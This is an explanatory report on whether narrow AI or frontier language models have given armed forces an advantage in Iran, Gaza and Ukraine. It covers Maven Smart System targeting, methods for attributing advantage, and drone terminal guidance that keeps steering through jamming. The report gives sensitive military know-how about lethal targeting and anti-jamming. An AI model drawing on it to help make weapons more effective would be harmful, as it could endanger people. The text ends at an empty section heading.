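# Frontier general-purpose models and narrow AI in war: which has produced military advantage

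## Narrow and general-purpose AI in military systems

Armed forces use two broad kinds of artificial intelligence. A narrow model does one job, such as marking vehicles in drone video or keeping a small drone on its target in the last seconds of flight. A frontier general-purpose model, such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, does many jobs through language, such as summarizing reports, answering questions, drafting plans and writing code. Armed forces have used one or both kinds in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, sometimes in the same software. Observers disagree about which kind has given any of them an advantage.

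The air campaign against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, made that disagreement public. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Within a week, The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a short version of a Washington Post report, credited Anthropic's language model with a central role. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, repeated a Wall Street Journal report that the model was used for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios.

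Forecast International, a defense market-research firm, judges in *AI in Iran* (2026) that the view of Claude as the main driver of US targeting appears mistaken, though not baseless. Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the software company Palantir built to put sensor data, AI detections and strike planning on one map. MSS already had computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The monitoring group Airwars reports that Central Command's technology chief said that month that computer vision had helped to identify threats. CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates the partnership that brought Claude onto classified networks to November 2024, nine months after those strikes, in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

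Language models can still matter despite arriving late. CSIS also relays an estimate, with no stated method, from one unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government. The official said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. Faster targeting does not by itself show military advantage. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found that nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking at US forces in the region and no conclusive victory was in sight.

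The US military took up narrow AI about six years before general-purpose models. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took its place. US forces tried early versions in Somalia, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm there. Language models followed in 2023, when Palantir published a demonstration of an analyst typing questions to an assistant and receiving proposed plans. The demonstration illustrated future features. Weapons that fire by themselves are older than either technology. The Patriot air defense system, for example, can engage targets without further human action and contains no AI in the modern sense, according to the Hoover Institution.

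### Training data, range of tasks and hardware

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks. The two differ first in the data they are trained on.

Object detectors are the most common narrow models in targeting. Their developers collect images in which people have drawn boxes around tanks, launchers and aircraft. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, whenever the model gets a box or a label wrong. The early layers learn to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into whole objects. Given a new image, the finished detector returns only boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. One group of Project Maven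 detectors was trained on at least four million labeled military objects, according to *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, an essay by benvanroo, a former Maven participant who now runs a defense AI company.

A large language model (LLM) learns from far broader material, including web text, books and code. According to Bengio and colleagues, its first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model with further examples and feedback. Few companies build leading systems from scratch because each costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier general-purpose model is one of the most capable of its time. GPT-4 Turbo was one in 2023 but no longer is. Most frontier models are LLMs that also accept images or sound. A general-purpose model that accepts images and answers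 in words is called a vision-language model.

Narrow and general-purpose models also differ in speed and in where they can run. By benvanroo's figures, a common family of detectors processes more than 80 frames a second, while an LLM needs seconds for a single image. In three seconds, a truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour moves 50 meters. A small detector also fits on edge hardware, the computer carried on the drone itself. A frontier model runs in a data center, so a drone that relies on one needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

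The gap between general-purpose models and dedicated detectors may be smaller in accuracy than in speed. benvanroo estimates that the Claude models of early 2026 come within 7 or 8 percent of dedicated detectors at recognizing whether an image contains a military object. This is an informed guess, which he made by adjusting published results for an older OpenAI model upward. The Hoover Institution notes that a model's output is more likely to be wrong the further the input departs from its training data, and this weakness applies to both kinds of model. War constantly produces unfamiliar inputs because the enemy deliberately hides, paints and moves things.

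### Models and the systems around them

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The distinction matters more in war than in an office because a military system also includes sensors, data links, map software, weapons and the people who make decisions. For example, *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes MSS as a platform that hosts many tools, and Forecast International stresses that only some parts of MSS are AI.

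The first day's figure of 1,000 targets reflects the whole apparatus of aircraft, missiles, planners, years of intelligence files and several kinds of software, so it does not by itself measure what any one model added.

Failures are just as hard to attribute to either kind of AI. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 160 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. According to preliminary US findings summarized by Forecast International, the intelligence record still listed it as part of the base, although it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. RUSI calls this a human error. A better detector would probably not have helped, because the record was out of date. benvanroo argues that an LLM could have made such an error harder to notice, because a table shows a date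 of 2013 or an empty field, while a fluent paragraph about the same building may omit that detail. He does not know whether that happened at Minab.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from choosing what to attack to checking the damage. The US version, set out in the manual Joint Publication 3-60, has six phases. Different kinds of model fit different phases, and some of the work needs no learned model.

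1. The commander states the objectives. This is work with words, and an LLM can turn loose guidance into structured criteria for a search. Older language software could do little more than match keywords and fill templates.

2. Intelligence staff develop and rank targets. They build a database of thousands of candidates from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, together with a no-strike list of places such as schools. Detectors search the imagery. For pulling names and places out of reports, benvanroo estimates that a small language model tuned for the job comes within 1 to 3 points of Claude. He sees the LLM's best case in filtering for lawful targets, where someone must compare rules of engagement, legal opinions and reports of civilians nearby. He guesses a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points there, and adds that mistakes at this step are the most lethal.

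3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the blast and the likely civilian harm. Conventional physics software does the calculation. An LLM might supply context, for instance how many people use a building at a given hour.

4. The commander decides and assigns forces, with a lawyer advising on the consequences. Optimization software can pair targets with available aircraft or launchers and, for a well-specified problem, prove that the pairing is the best one. An LLM can draft courses of action, that is, proposed ways to carry out the mission with their forces, timing and risks.

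5. Staff plan the mission and units carry it out. Planners break the war plan into orders for the aircraft up to two days ahead, a job with plenty of text in it. Execution then runs through its own short sequence: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose the means of attack, engage, assess. Tracking a moving vehicle takes many decisions a second, which favors narrow models.

6. Analysts assess the result. Computer vision can compare images from before and after the strike, and an LLM can read the damage reports. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that MSS with Claude could review such reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

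Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, similarly found LLMs well suited to summaries, reports and text analysis but ruled out real-time use because of delay. Their evidence is thin, since they questioned Microsoft's Copilot, then built on GPT-4 Turbo, about its own military uses and judged the answers, with only a few trials of summarizing. The difference in speed supports this division of labor better than their evidence does.

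People are still involved in every phase. Forecast International reports that humans select all targets under existing US policy, but doubts that they can properly check each step at the pace of the Iran campaign.

### A test for classifying a system

Many military systems are not labelled as using narrow or general-purpose AI, and press reports often call both "AI". Three questions help distinguish them: whether the developers trained the model for this task, whether it does other tasks without retraining, and whether the system depends on a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that build the most capable models.

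A model is narrow if its developers trained it for the task it performs and it can do little else. It is general-purpose if it can handle other tasks without retraining, regardless of what its developers intended. A military system is evidence for frontier models in particular only if it depends on a frontier laboratory.

Whether a model counts as narrow or general-purpose should depend more on the range of tasks it can do than on its size. As an indicative test, the European Commission's guidelines for the EU's AI law treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above this threshold still falls outside the category if it only transcribes speech. By the same reasoning, an army's model for transcribing intercepted calls is narrow, however large it is.

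A military system depends on an AI laboratory in operation if it would stop working, or work worse, as soon as the laboratory cut off access. It depends on the laboratory in development if its builders needed the laboratory's model to make it but the finished system runs without it. Four cases show why this difference matters.

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training its own LLM on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The Jerusalem Post gives the training data as about 100 billion words and notes that the investigation did not establish whether the army had deployed the tool. The best label for the model is general-purpose but outside the frontier. Its data are specialized and its purpose is intelligence, but a model that answers whatever an officer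 asks about those conversations does many tasks. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment, so a single pass over 100 billion words would reach the EU threshold only for a model of very roughly 100 billion parameters. A smaller model could fall below the threshold and still be general in use. If Unit 8200 started from weights that a frontier laboratory had published, the laboratory contributed only to development.

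A vision-language model on a drone is also general-purpose, because the same model can describe a road, read a sign or look for a truck on request. So is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and instructions and returns motor commands. Whether either is frontier AI depends on where it runs. A small open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, runs on the drone without its maker's permission and does not count as frontier. A drone that sends its pictures to Claude or Gemini in a data center depends on a frontier model and loses access to it when the link fails. The onboard model becomes a borderline case if engineers retrain it on vehicle images until it can do nothing else, because it is then a narrow model that began as a general-purpose one.

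The third case is a detector that learned from a general-purpose model's labels. For example, a frontier model might mark the vehicles in a million aerial photographs, and engineers might then train a small detector on the result. This is related to distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have passed on advanced skills with as few as 1,000 examples. The detector in flight is narrow in every respect, and no laboratory can switch it off. The frontier model contributed cheaper or faster labeling. The value of this depends on the alternative, which for Maven was a set of millions of labeled objects. If people could have labeled the photographs in time, the frontier model saved money and perhaps some weeks. Otherwise, the army would not have had the detector when it needed it without the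 frontier model.

AI agents that write code raise the same problem on a larger scale. Targeting software written by an agent may contain no language model when it runs, in which case it is classified by the parts that do run, such as a detector, an optimizer or a map. If software counted as frontier AI because an agent wrote it, almost all new software would soon qualify. An army still depends on its coding agent over a period of months, because without the agent it would repair and adapt its software more slowly. CSIS found no public statement from the US government or its contractors on whether agents write MSS code. Reuters, as quoted by benvanroo, described MSS workflows "built using Claude code", which could mean Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, or code that calls on Claude.

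## How to tell which component gave a military advantage

The Maven estimate that CSIS relayed, of faster targeting with each kind of AI, concerns only speed. A force that finds targets faster may hit no more of them, and a force that hits more may still lose the war. "Military advantage" can mean at least five things:

1. Speed: people or machines finish a task sooner, for instance searching a set of satellite images in two hours when it used to take twelve.
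2. Throughput: the force processes more targets in a given time.
3. Hits per weapon: more of the bombs, missiles or drones that the force launches destroy their targets.
4. Campaign result: the force does better at an operational aim, such as cutting a supply route or holding a town.
5. War result: the side comes closer to its political aims at a cost it can accept.

ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a doctrine manual that the US armed services share, uses a coarser division, between measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. Measures of performance, such as the number of sorties (flights by single aircraft) against approved targets, gauge how well a force carries out an action. Measures of effectiveness, such as the number of enemy patrols near a city, track change in the situation that the commander wants to alter. According to the manual, completing a task does not prove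 an effect, because it may have been the wrong task, the force may have done it poorly, or the enemy may have countered it.

Speed and throughput are measures of performance. Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that a model gives a military advantage only as part of a system that acts, and that someone must then measure the effect. For a drone that steers itself at a tank, their measure is whether it hits the tank.

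### Sorties and bombs in Vietnam

The US bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, Operation Rolling Thunder, shows how a gain at one level may not produce a gain at the next. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, sorties rose from 55,000 in 1965, when the campaign lasted only ten months, to 148,000 in 1966. The weight of bombs dropped rose from 33,000 to 128,000 tons, and the loss rate fell from 0.66 to 0.39 percent of attack sorties.

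Estimated damage rose from $70 million in 1965 to $130 million in 1966, but the tonnage of bombs grew much faster, so each ton did about half as much damage as the year before. The CIA calculated that the United States spent $9.60 to inflict a dollar of damage in 1966, up from $6.60 in 1965.

The campaign aimed mainly to reduce the flow of supplies to communist forces in the South and to weaken the North's will to fight. In January 1967 the CIA found no sign that the bombing had contributed materially to either aim. Aircraft had destroyed 76 percent of the fuel storage on the Joint Chiefs' target list, but only after the North had dispersed its fuel. Repair crews restored or bypassed nearly all the fallen bridges. The North's allies sent about $730 million in aid in 1966, more than five times the value of the damage.

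Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, adds that the communist forces in the South fought so rarely that in August 1967 they needed only 34 tons of outside supplies a day, less than 1 percent of North Vietnam's daily imports. He also writes that when sorties became the measure of success, the Air Force and Navy competed to fly the most, and a high count often led to promotion. During a bomb shortage in 1966, pilots flew with partial loads to keep the count up, and one attacked a major bridge with only his cannon.

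Admiral Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, blamed political limits. He complained that only about 1 percent of some 81,000 sorties were flown against targets on the Joint Chiefs' list. Washington lifted many of the restrictions in 1967, which partly tested his explanation. According to the Pentagon's history, the advocates of air power were wrong again.

US bombing worked better in 1972 because North Vietnam had changed how it fought. That spring it attacked with more than 100,000 troops, backed by tanks and heavy artillery. This force needed a great deal of fuel and ammunition, and Clodfelter finds that strikes on supply lines were finally effective. The bombing still did not secure the original aim of an independent, noncommunist South Vietnam, which fell less than two years after the last US raid in the region.

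In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) compares the Iran campaign with Vietnam and finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of US strikes without bringing strategic success.

### Marginal contribution

Even where the result improved, several things usually changed at once. The marginal contribution of a component is how much the result changes when a force adds that component and keeps the rest the same. It can be a difference (hours saved) or a ratio (times faster). According to the National Academies' *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (2013), Army analysts also use measures of performance and effectiveness to find the relative contributions of several factors.

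The answer can depend on the order in which the components arrive. Suppose a hypothetical strike takes 20 hours: 12 to search imagery, 7 to gather other data and plan, and 1 to fly. A detector cuts the search to 2 hours, and a language model cuts gathering and planning to 2.

| Tools in use | Search | Gather and plan | Fly | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| Detector only | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
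| Language model only | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

How much each tool appears to contribute depends on which is added first, even though the tools and the final result are the same. If the detector comes first, it doubles the speed of the strike (20 hours to 10) and the language model doubles it again (10 to 5), so the two look equally valuable. If the language model comes first, it makes the strike only 1.33 times faster (20 hours to 15), and the detector then makes it 3 times faster (15 to 5).

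The detector saves 10 hours and the language model saves 5, whichever tool comes first. The ratios change because each compares a saving with the time that remained when the tool arrived. An analyst who wants a single ratio for each tool can average its ratios over both orders, as the Shapley value does in game theory. The geometric mean gives about 2.45 for the detector and 1.63 for the language model, which multiply to the full fourfold gain.

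The actual order of arrival is the right one for judging what a purchase achieved, but starting from the full system and removing a tool makes more sense for judging what a force would lose without it. In the example, losing the language model would lengthen the strike from 5 hours to 10, and losing the detector would lengthen it to 15. The Maven estimate follows the order of arrival, with computer vision first and language models second, so it cannot show what language models would have added without computer vision.

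The example also assumes that one team handles each strike from start to finish. If separate teams work on different strikes at the same time, the slowest step limits throughput. When searchers need 12 hours to find each target, faster planning doesn't produce more strikes. Adding a language model before the detector would therefore not raise throughput, but adding it after the detector would multiply throughput by 3.5, from one strike every 7 hours to one every 2.

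Some components are of little use without each other. Grossman and Goldman describe the "Tizzy angle", a simple rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to plot a fighter's course toward a bomber. It raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude. The rule required reports of the bombers' positions, which radar supplied, so there is no good way to divide credit for that rate between radar and the rule.

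Suppose the force in the invented example receives one missile a day. In ten days, a single team has time for 12 strikes with no AI, 24 with the detector and 48 with both tools. But it has only ten missiles, so it carries out ten strikes with or without the tools. The tools might still help it catch a moving target or choose a better one.

Something like this happened in the Iran war. US forces used $22.3 billion of munitions between February 28 and June 30, and the Pentagon's inspector general found "strategic inventory shortfalls" as a result, according to CBS News' *Defense Department's inspector says U.S. is facing munition shortfall* (2026). In July, President Trump reportedly called off a major attack because of a shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*, 2026). Faster targeting does not replenish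 interceptors. This limit does not apply to every weapon. Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, found some US stocks in good shape in November and a few critically short.

### Kinds of evidence and their biases

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how well they can support the claim that a component gave an advantage in war.

| Evidence | What it is best for | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Combat records | Hits per weapon and campaign results | Many things change at once, and the force decides what to release |
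| Controlled tests | Marginal contribution to speed and accuracy | Simplified tasks and no real enemy |
| Exercises | Whether staff can use a system together | Organizers choose the scenario and often want a success |
| Official statements | Whether and where a force uses a system | Officials defend their policies and budgets |
| Anonymous officials | Facts that secrecy hides | Outsiders cannot check the method or the motive |
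| Vendor claims | What a product is meant to do | The seller gains from good figures |
| Contracts | What a government planned to buy | They record intentions, not use or results |

Combat records rank above controlled tests here because only combat includes an enemy who adapts. Controlled tests are better at showing what one component adds, because testers can hold everything else constant. In combat, a rise in a unit's hit rate after it receives new software could also come from better pilots, weaker jamming or easier targets. ALSSA recommends recording a baseline before the operation and looking for evidence against the favored explanation. In its example, enemies fire on stealth aircraft more often than before. The obvious explanation is better radar, so analysts should check whether the enemy is tracking the aircraft by radar at all.

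Auditors have used combat records to correct claims by vendors and officials before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit for Congress, found many such claims overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. It calculated that aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed. The declassified audit appeared six years after the war. A critic quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine disputed its reading of the records, objecting that it treated guided and unguided weapons as much alike.

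Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a case of bias in official reports. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones were becoming obsolete, and some units left them behind when they deployed. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after it announced it was ending the program. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to object. His own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

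An official statement deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of the government that issues it. One example is the inspector general's finding of a munitions shortfall, which contradicted Trump's assertions of full stocks (Al-Monitor, *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall*, 2026).

Anonymous officials sometimes reveal things that named officials would not. Unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *Low stockpiles of US long-range precision missile raise concerns* said that the United States had used "virtually all" of its long-range precision missiles in the war. But readers can't tell who counted the missiles or how many were left. The Maven estimate has the same weakness.

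Contracts are the weakest evidence of advantage, since a government can sign one for a system that arrives late or never works. Even large announced programs can fall far short. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative, launched in 2023, was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but Steckler reports that it had delivered only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. A contract ceiling, the most a contract may pay, is even weaker evidence because actual spending can be far lower.

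Secrecy also skews the comparison between narrow and general-purpose AI. Drone units can publish footage of their attacks, although they have good reason to leave out the misses. Staff who use a language model on a classified network produce summaries and plans that outsiders rarely see. There will therefore be more public evidence for narrow AI even if both kinds help equally. A lack of public evidence for language models is only a weak reason to think they don't help, though it can't be used to argue that they do.

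### Evidence for narrow AI, frontier models or neither

Evidence would favor narrow AI if hits per weapon rose when units added a detector or terminal guidance (software that steers a drone to a chosen target in the last stretch of flight) while crews, drones and jamming stayed the same. The case would be stronger if the gain also appeared in units without a language model, or before language models arrived. Better campaign results would strengthen it further, for example if units with the detector or guidance software stopped attacks that similar units without it could not.

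Showing that frontier models gave an advantage requires two comparisons. The first compares the same staff, using the same detectors, with and without a language model. Faster planning would show an advantage in speed, but fewer mistaken targets or better use of scarce missiles would matter more. The second compares a frontier model with a smaller or open-weight one. Grossman and Goldman argue that a force does not need the most advanced model, only one good enough to use in a working system. They note that smaller, specialized models found some of the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. If a small language model did the staff's work equally well, the advantage would come from language models in general rather than from the frontier laboratories' models. There would be good evidence for the frontier model if a force lost access to it, performed worse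 and could not recover with a weaker replacement.

Neither kind of AI would explain a military advantage if comparable units without it improved just as much, or if the result came from larger missile stocks, control of the air or older intelligence files. Nor would it explain an advantage in the campaign or the war if only speed and throughput rose. If two armies used the same model and got very different results, that would suggest organization made the difference. Grossman and Goldman list common reasons why models fail in use: some never leave the laboratory, some connect poorly to operational systems, and some reach users who have had too little training.

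The evidence might also show that removing either the narrow or the frontier AI would undo most of the gain. The advantage would then come from using them together, and any division of credit between them would be arbitrary.

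## Machine vision on drones in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine provide the best evidence so far that narrow AI can make weapons hit their targets more often. Most are FPV ("first-person view") drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from an onboard camera. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reported that onboard AI raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If that is even roughly right, drones with an onboard computer costing a few hundred dollars or less hit their targets far more often than most pilots do without one.

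### Why piloted drones fail

An FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer transmits strong noise on the same frequencies so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Because radio signals weaken with distance, a jammer near the target has an advantage. As the drone approaches, the pilot's signal gets weaker and the noise gets stronger.

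Bondar writes that Russia uses portable jammers, which protect a radius of roughly 200–300 meters around valuable equipment, and larger stations with their own generators, which disrupt signals over much wider areas. The portable jammers cut the link between pilot and drone on the final approach, when steering matters most. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour needs about nine seconds to cross the last 250 meters, and without commands it will probably miss a moving target. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

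FPV drones also fail for reasons other than jamming. Hills and buildings block radio waves, so a drone can lose contact with its pilot as it descends. Pilots control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, and the signal can lag by two to three seconds, while a car moving at 40 kilometers an hour travels 22 to 33 meters. Operators at the front told Bondar that FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while those flown by highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. Skilled pilots face much the same jamming as unskilled ones, so a lack of skill must explain many of the failures.

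### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, a computer on the drone takes over steering from the pilot for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot still flies the drone to the area by radio and looks for a target, on many systems with the help of detection software. According to CSIS, the range at which such software recognizes targets has grown from 300 meters to about 1 kilometer on average in combat, and up to 2 kilometers in good conditions.

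The pilot then confirms the target and flips a switch. A tracking algorithm finds the target in each new video frame, and a second algorithm converts the target's position in the frame into flight commands. If the target drifts to the left of the frame, the drone turns left. Both algorithms run entirely on the drone and need no radio link. Since the pilot can lock on from outside the 200–300 meters that a portable jammer protects, the drone is already steering itself when it enters the jammed area.

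NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance unit steers a drone for the last 500 meters. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. After a red flash on the monitor showed that the system had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew to the car. The test shows that the guidance works, but because it took place in an open field with a cooperative driver, it gives little evidence of how often the guidance works under fire.

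Some systems also help before the lock. The VGI-9, which manufacturers told CSIS is one of the most widely used, shows the pilot how badly noise is degrading the signal. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. This requires no image recognition. After the lock, a pilot who still has a connection can nudge the drone toward a weaker part of the vehicle.

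A drone can navigate without GPS even if it lacks terminal guidance. Its computer compares successive pictures of the ground to estimate how far and in which direction the drone has moved. Small errors add up, so the computer also corrects the drone's estimated position by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images. Steckler notes that this satellite comparison works best at high altitude, where the images provide many points of comparison, and that low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent reference.

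Ukraine's long-range drones need such navigation to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the border, often on routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. CSIS reports that one of these drones, the Lyutyi, was responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. AI helped the Lyutyi reach its targets, but in early 2025 it still relied mainly on manual control for its final approach.

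### Models, hardware and accuracy

The models on these drones are small. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* explains that Ukrainian developers mostly start from free, open-source vision models and retrain them on combat footage. They often tailor the footage to one sector of the front and one type of drone, because a model trained on pictures from high-flying reconnaissance aircraft may do badly on an FPV drone's low-altitude view. Companies train their models on government computers and take away only the finished guidance software, in encrypted form.

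One such product, ZIR, distinguishes infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, tanks, artillery and a few other categories. It cannot read a report or plan a mission, and no AI laboratory can switch it off, so it counts as narrow on all three questions set out earlier. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that his company's AI was "very different" from the kind in the data centers that power Claude. Using a frontier model would require a radio link, which terminal guidance is meant to make unnecessary. Vision-language models small enough to run on board are still too slow, and Steckler finds that they are largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

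Frontier models may still play some part in development. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Russian operators are handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents.

The hardware is cheap, though published prices differ. In March 2025, CSIS reported that The Fourth Law's module, a camera and a small computer board with software, cost around $50 to $100. Steckler gave a figure of $300 per drone in August 2026. The higher figure may be for a newer product, or it may be the sale price rather than the cost of the parts. Both sides also use Nvidia's Jetson line of small computers, which Russia obtains through gray-market suppliers.

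Detection models are less accurate when they have to run on a drone's small computer. They must finish their calculations within a fraction of a second on little power, so developers use fewer layers or smaller images than they would in a laboratory. Steckler reports that the best detection models available for edge devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

The 30 percent loss does not mean 30 percent fewer hits, because tests of detectors usually measure how well a model finds and labels every object in a picture. Once a pilot has chosen a truck, the software only has to keep following it. The loss matters much more for a drone that has to find its own target, because it must also tell a tank from an inflatable decoy or a working vehicle from a wreck. Both armies use decoys and camouflage heavily, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models on new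 footage.

### What the CSIS hit rates measure

Bondar's figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a count of missions. She writes that interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed on the figures. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one company's claim but much weaker than mission records, because manufacturers benefit from high numbers and people in a small industry may be repeating the same estimate to each other.

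The rates refer to successful "target engagement", which Steckler reads as reaching the target. They do not measure how many targets the drones destroyed. Bondar's interviewees expected a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", close enough to hit a tank or a trench but not necessarily its most vulnerable point. Such a hit may only disable a tank.

Precision may stay low because tracking software follows the whole vehicle, and a hatch or engine cover may fill only a few pixels of the poor analog video that many FPV drones still use. ZIR's maker claims precision of about 90 centimeters, enough to hit a truck but often too coarse to pick a spot on a tank. A good pilot with a clear picture can aim for the weak spot, but nobody can correct the drone's aim once the link is lost.

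The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Bondar writes that AI makes strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed", but a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is a 3.5-fold to eightfold increase, or fivefold at the midpoints. Her figure is right only if the starting rate was close to 20 percent. Compared with highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, the increase is 1.4-fold to 2.7-fold.

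Terminal guidance thus seems to help the least skilled pilots most. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. An army that is losing experienced pilots may value this short training time as much as the resistance to jamming.

According to Breaking Defense, the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 meters, so a fivefold gain is possible only if most drones fail after the point where the pilot could have locked on. If 15 of 100 ordinary drones hit their targets, the software must turn 60 of the 85 failures, or about 70 percent, into hits to reach 75. Portable jammers, blocked signals near the ground and moving vehicles all cause late failures, so the gain may well be real. But terminal guidance can't save a drone that breaks down on the way or never finds a target.

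Some of the reported gain may also come from other factors. Crews that receive guided drones may get better cameras, since installing the module can mean replacing an analog camera with a digital one. They may also save these drones for large vehicles, which the software handles best. Bondar's comparison does not control for either factor. Terminal guidance probably produces a large gain, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

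### Cost per hit and the twelvefold claim

If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by that chance. At 15 percent a hit takes 6.7 drones, and at 75 percent it takes 1.3. Bondar's own figures are close, at one or two guided drones per target where crews used to need eight or nine. The table adds costs, assuming a $500 drone.

| Case | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Cost per drone | Cost per hit |
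|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 15% | 6.7 | $500 | about $3,300 |
| Guidance, $300 module | 75% | 1.3 | $800 | about $1,070 |
| Guidance, $75 module | 75% | 1.3 | $575 | about $770 |
| Guidance with half the reported gain, $300 module | 45% | 2.2 | $800 | about $1,780 |
| Skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $500 | $1,250 |

Guidance can lower the cost per hit even if its claimed hit rate is greatly exaggerated. With a $300 module, a guided drone has to hit only 24 percent of the time to match an ordinary pilot's cost per hit. But a skilled pilot who hits 50 percent of the time without guidance spends $1,000 per hit, slightly less than the guided drone. Low precision could also reduce the benefit, although guided hits would have to do less than a third as much damage as an ordinary pilot's to cancel it.

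These sums exclude personnel. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, a typical FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander. If a crew needs one or two flights instead of seven, it can attack more targets in a day and spends less time within reach of Russian fire.

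Ukraine had no public target for guided drones, but Bondar estimated that its military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. On the day she published her study, Breaking Defense concluded that a million drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

The claim does not hold for a fleet of fixed size. If a share *f* of the fleet becomes *m* times as effective and the rest stays the same, total hits grow by a factor of 1 − *f* + *fm*. With half the fleet improved, hits double when *m* is 3 and grow by a factor of 2.5 when *m* is 4. Even the fivefold gain at the midpoint of Bondar's rates would only triple hits. If guidance made every drone four times as effective, hits would quadruple. To get twelve times as many hits with half the fleet guided, Ukraine would also have to launch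 about five to six times as many drones.

Additional hits are also worth less once the easy targets are gone. Doubling the drone fleet's output would still be a major gain for such a cheap tool.

### Fiber-optic drones

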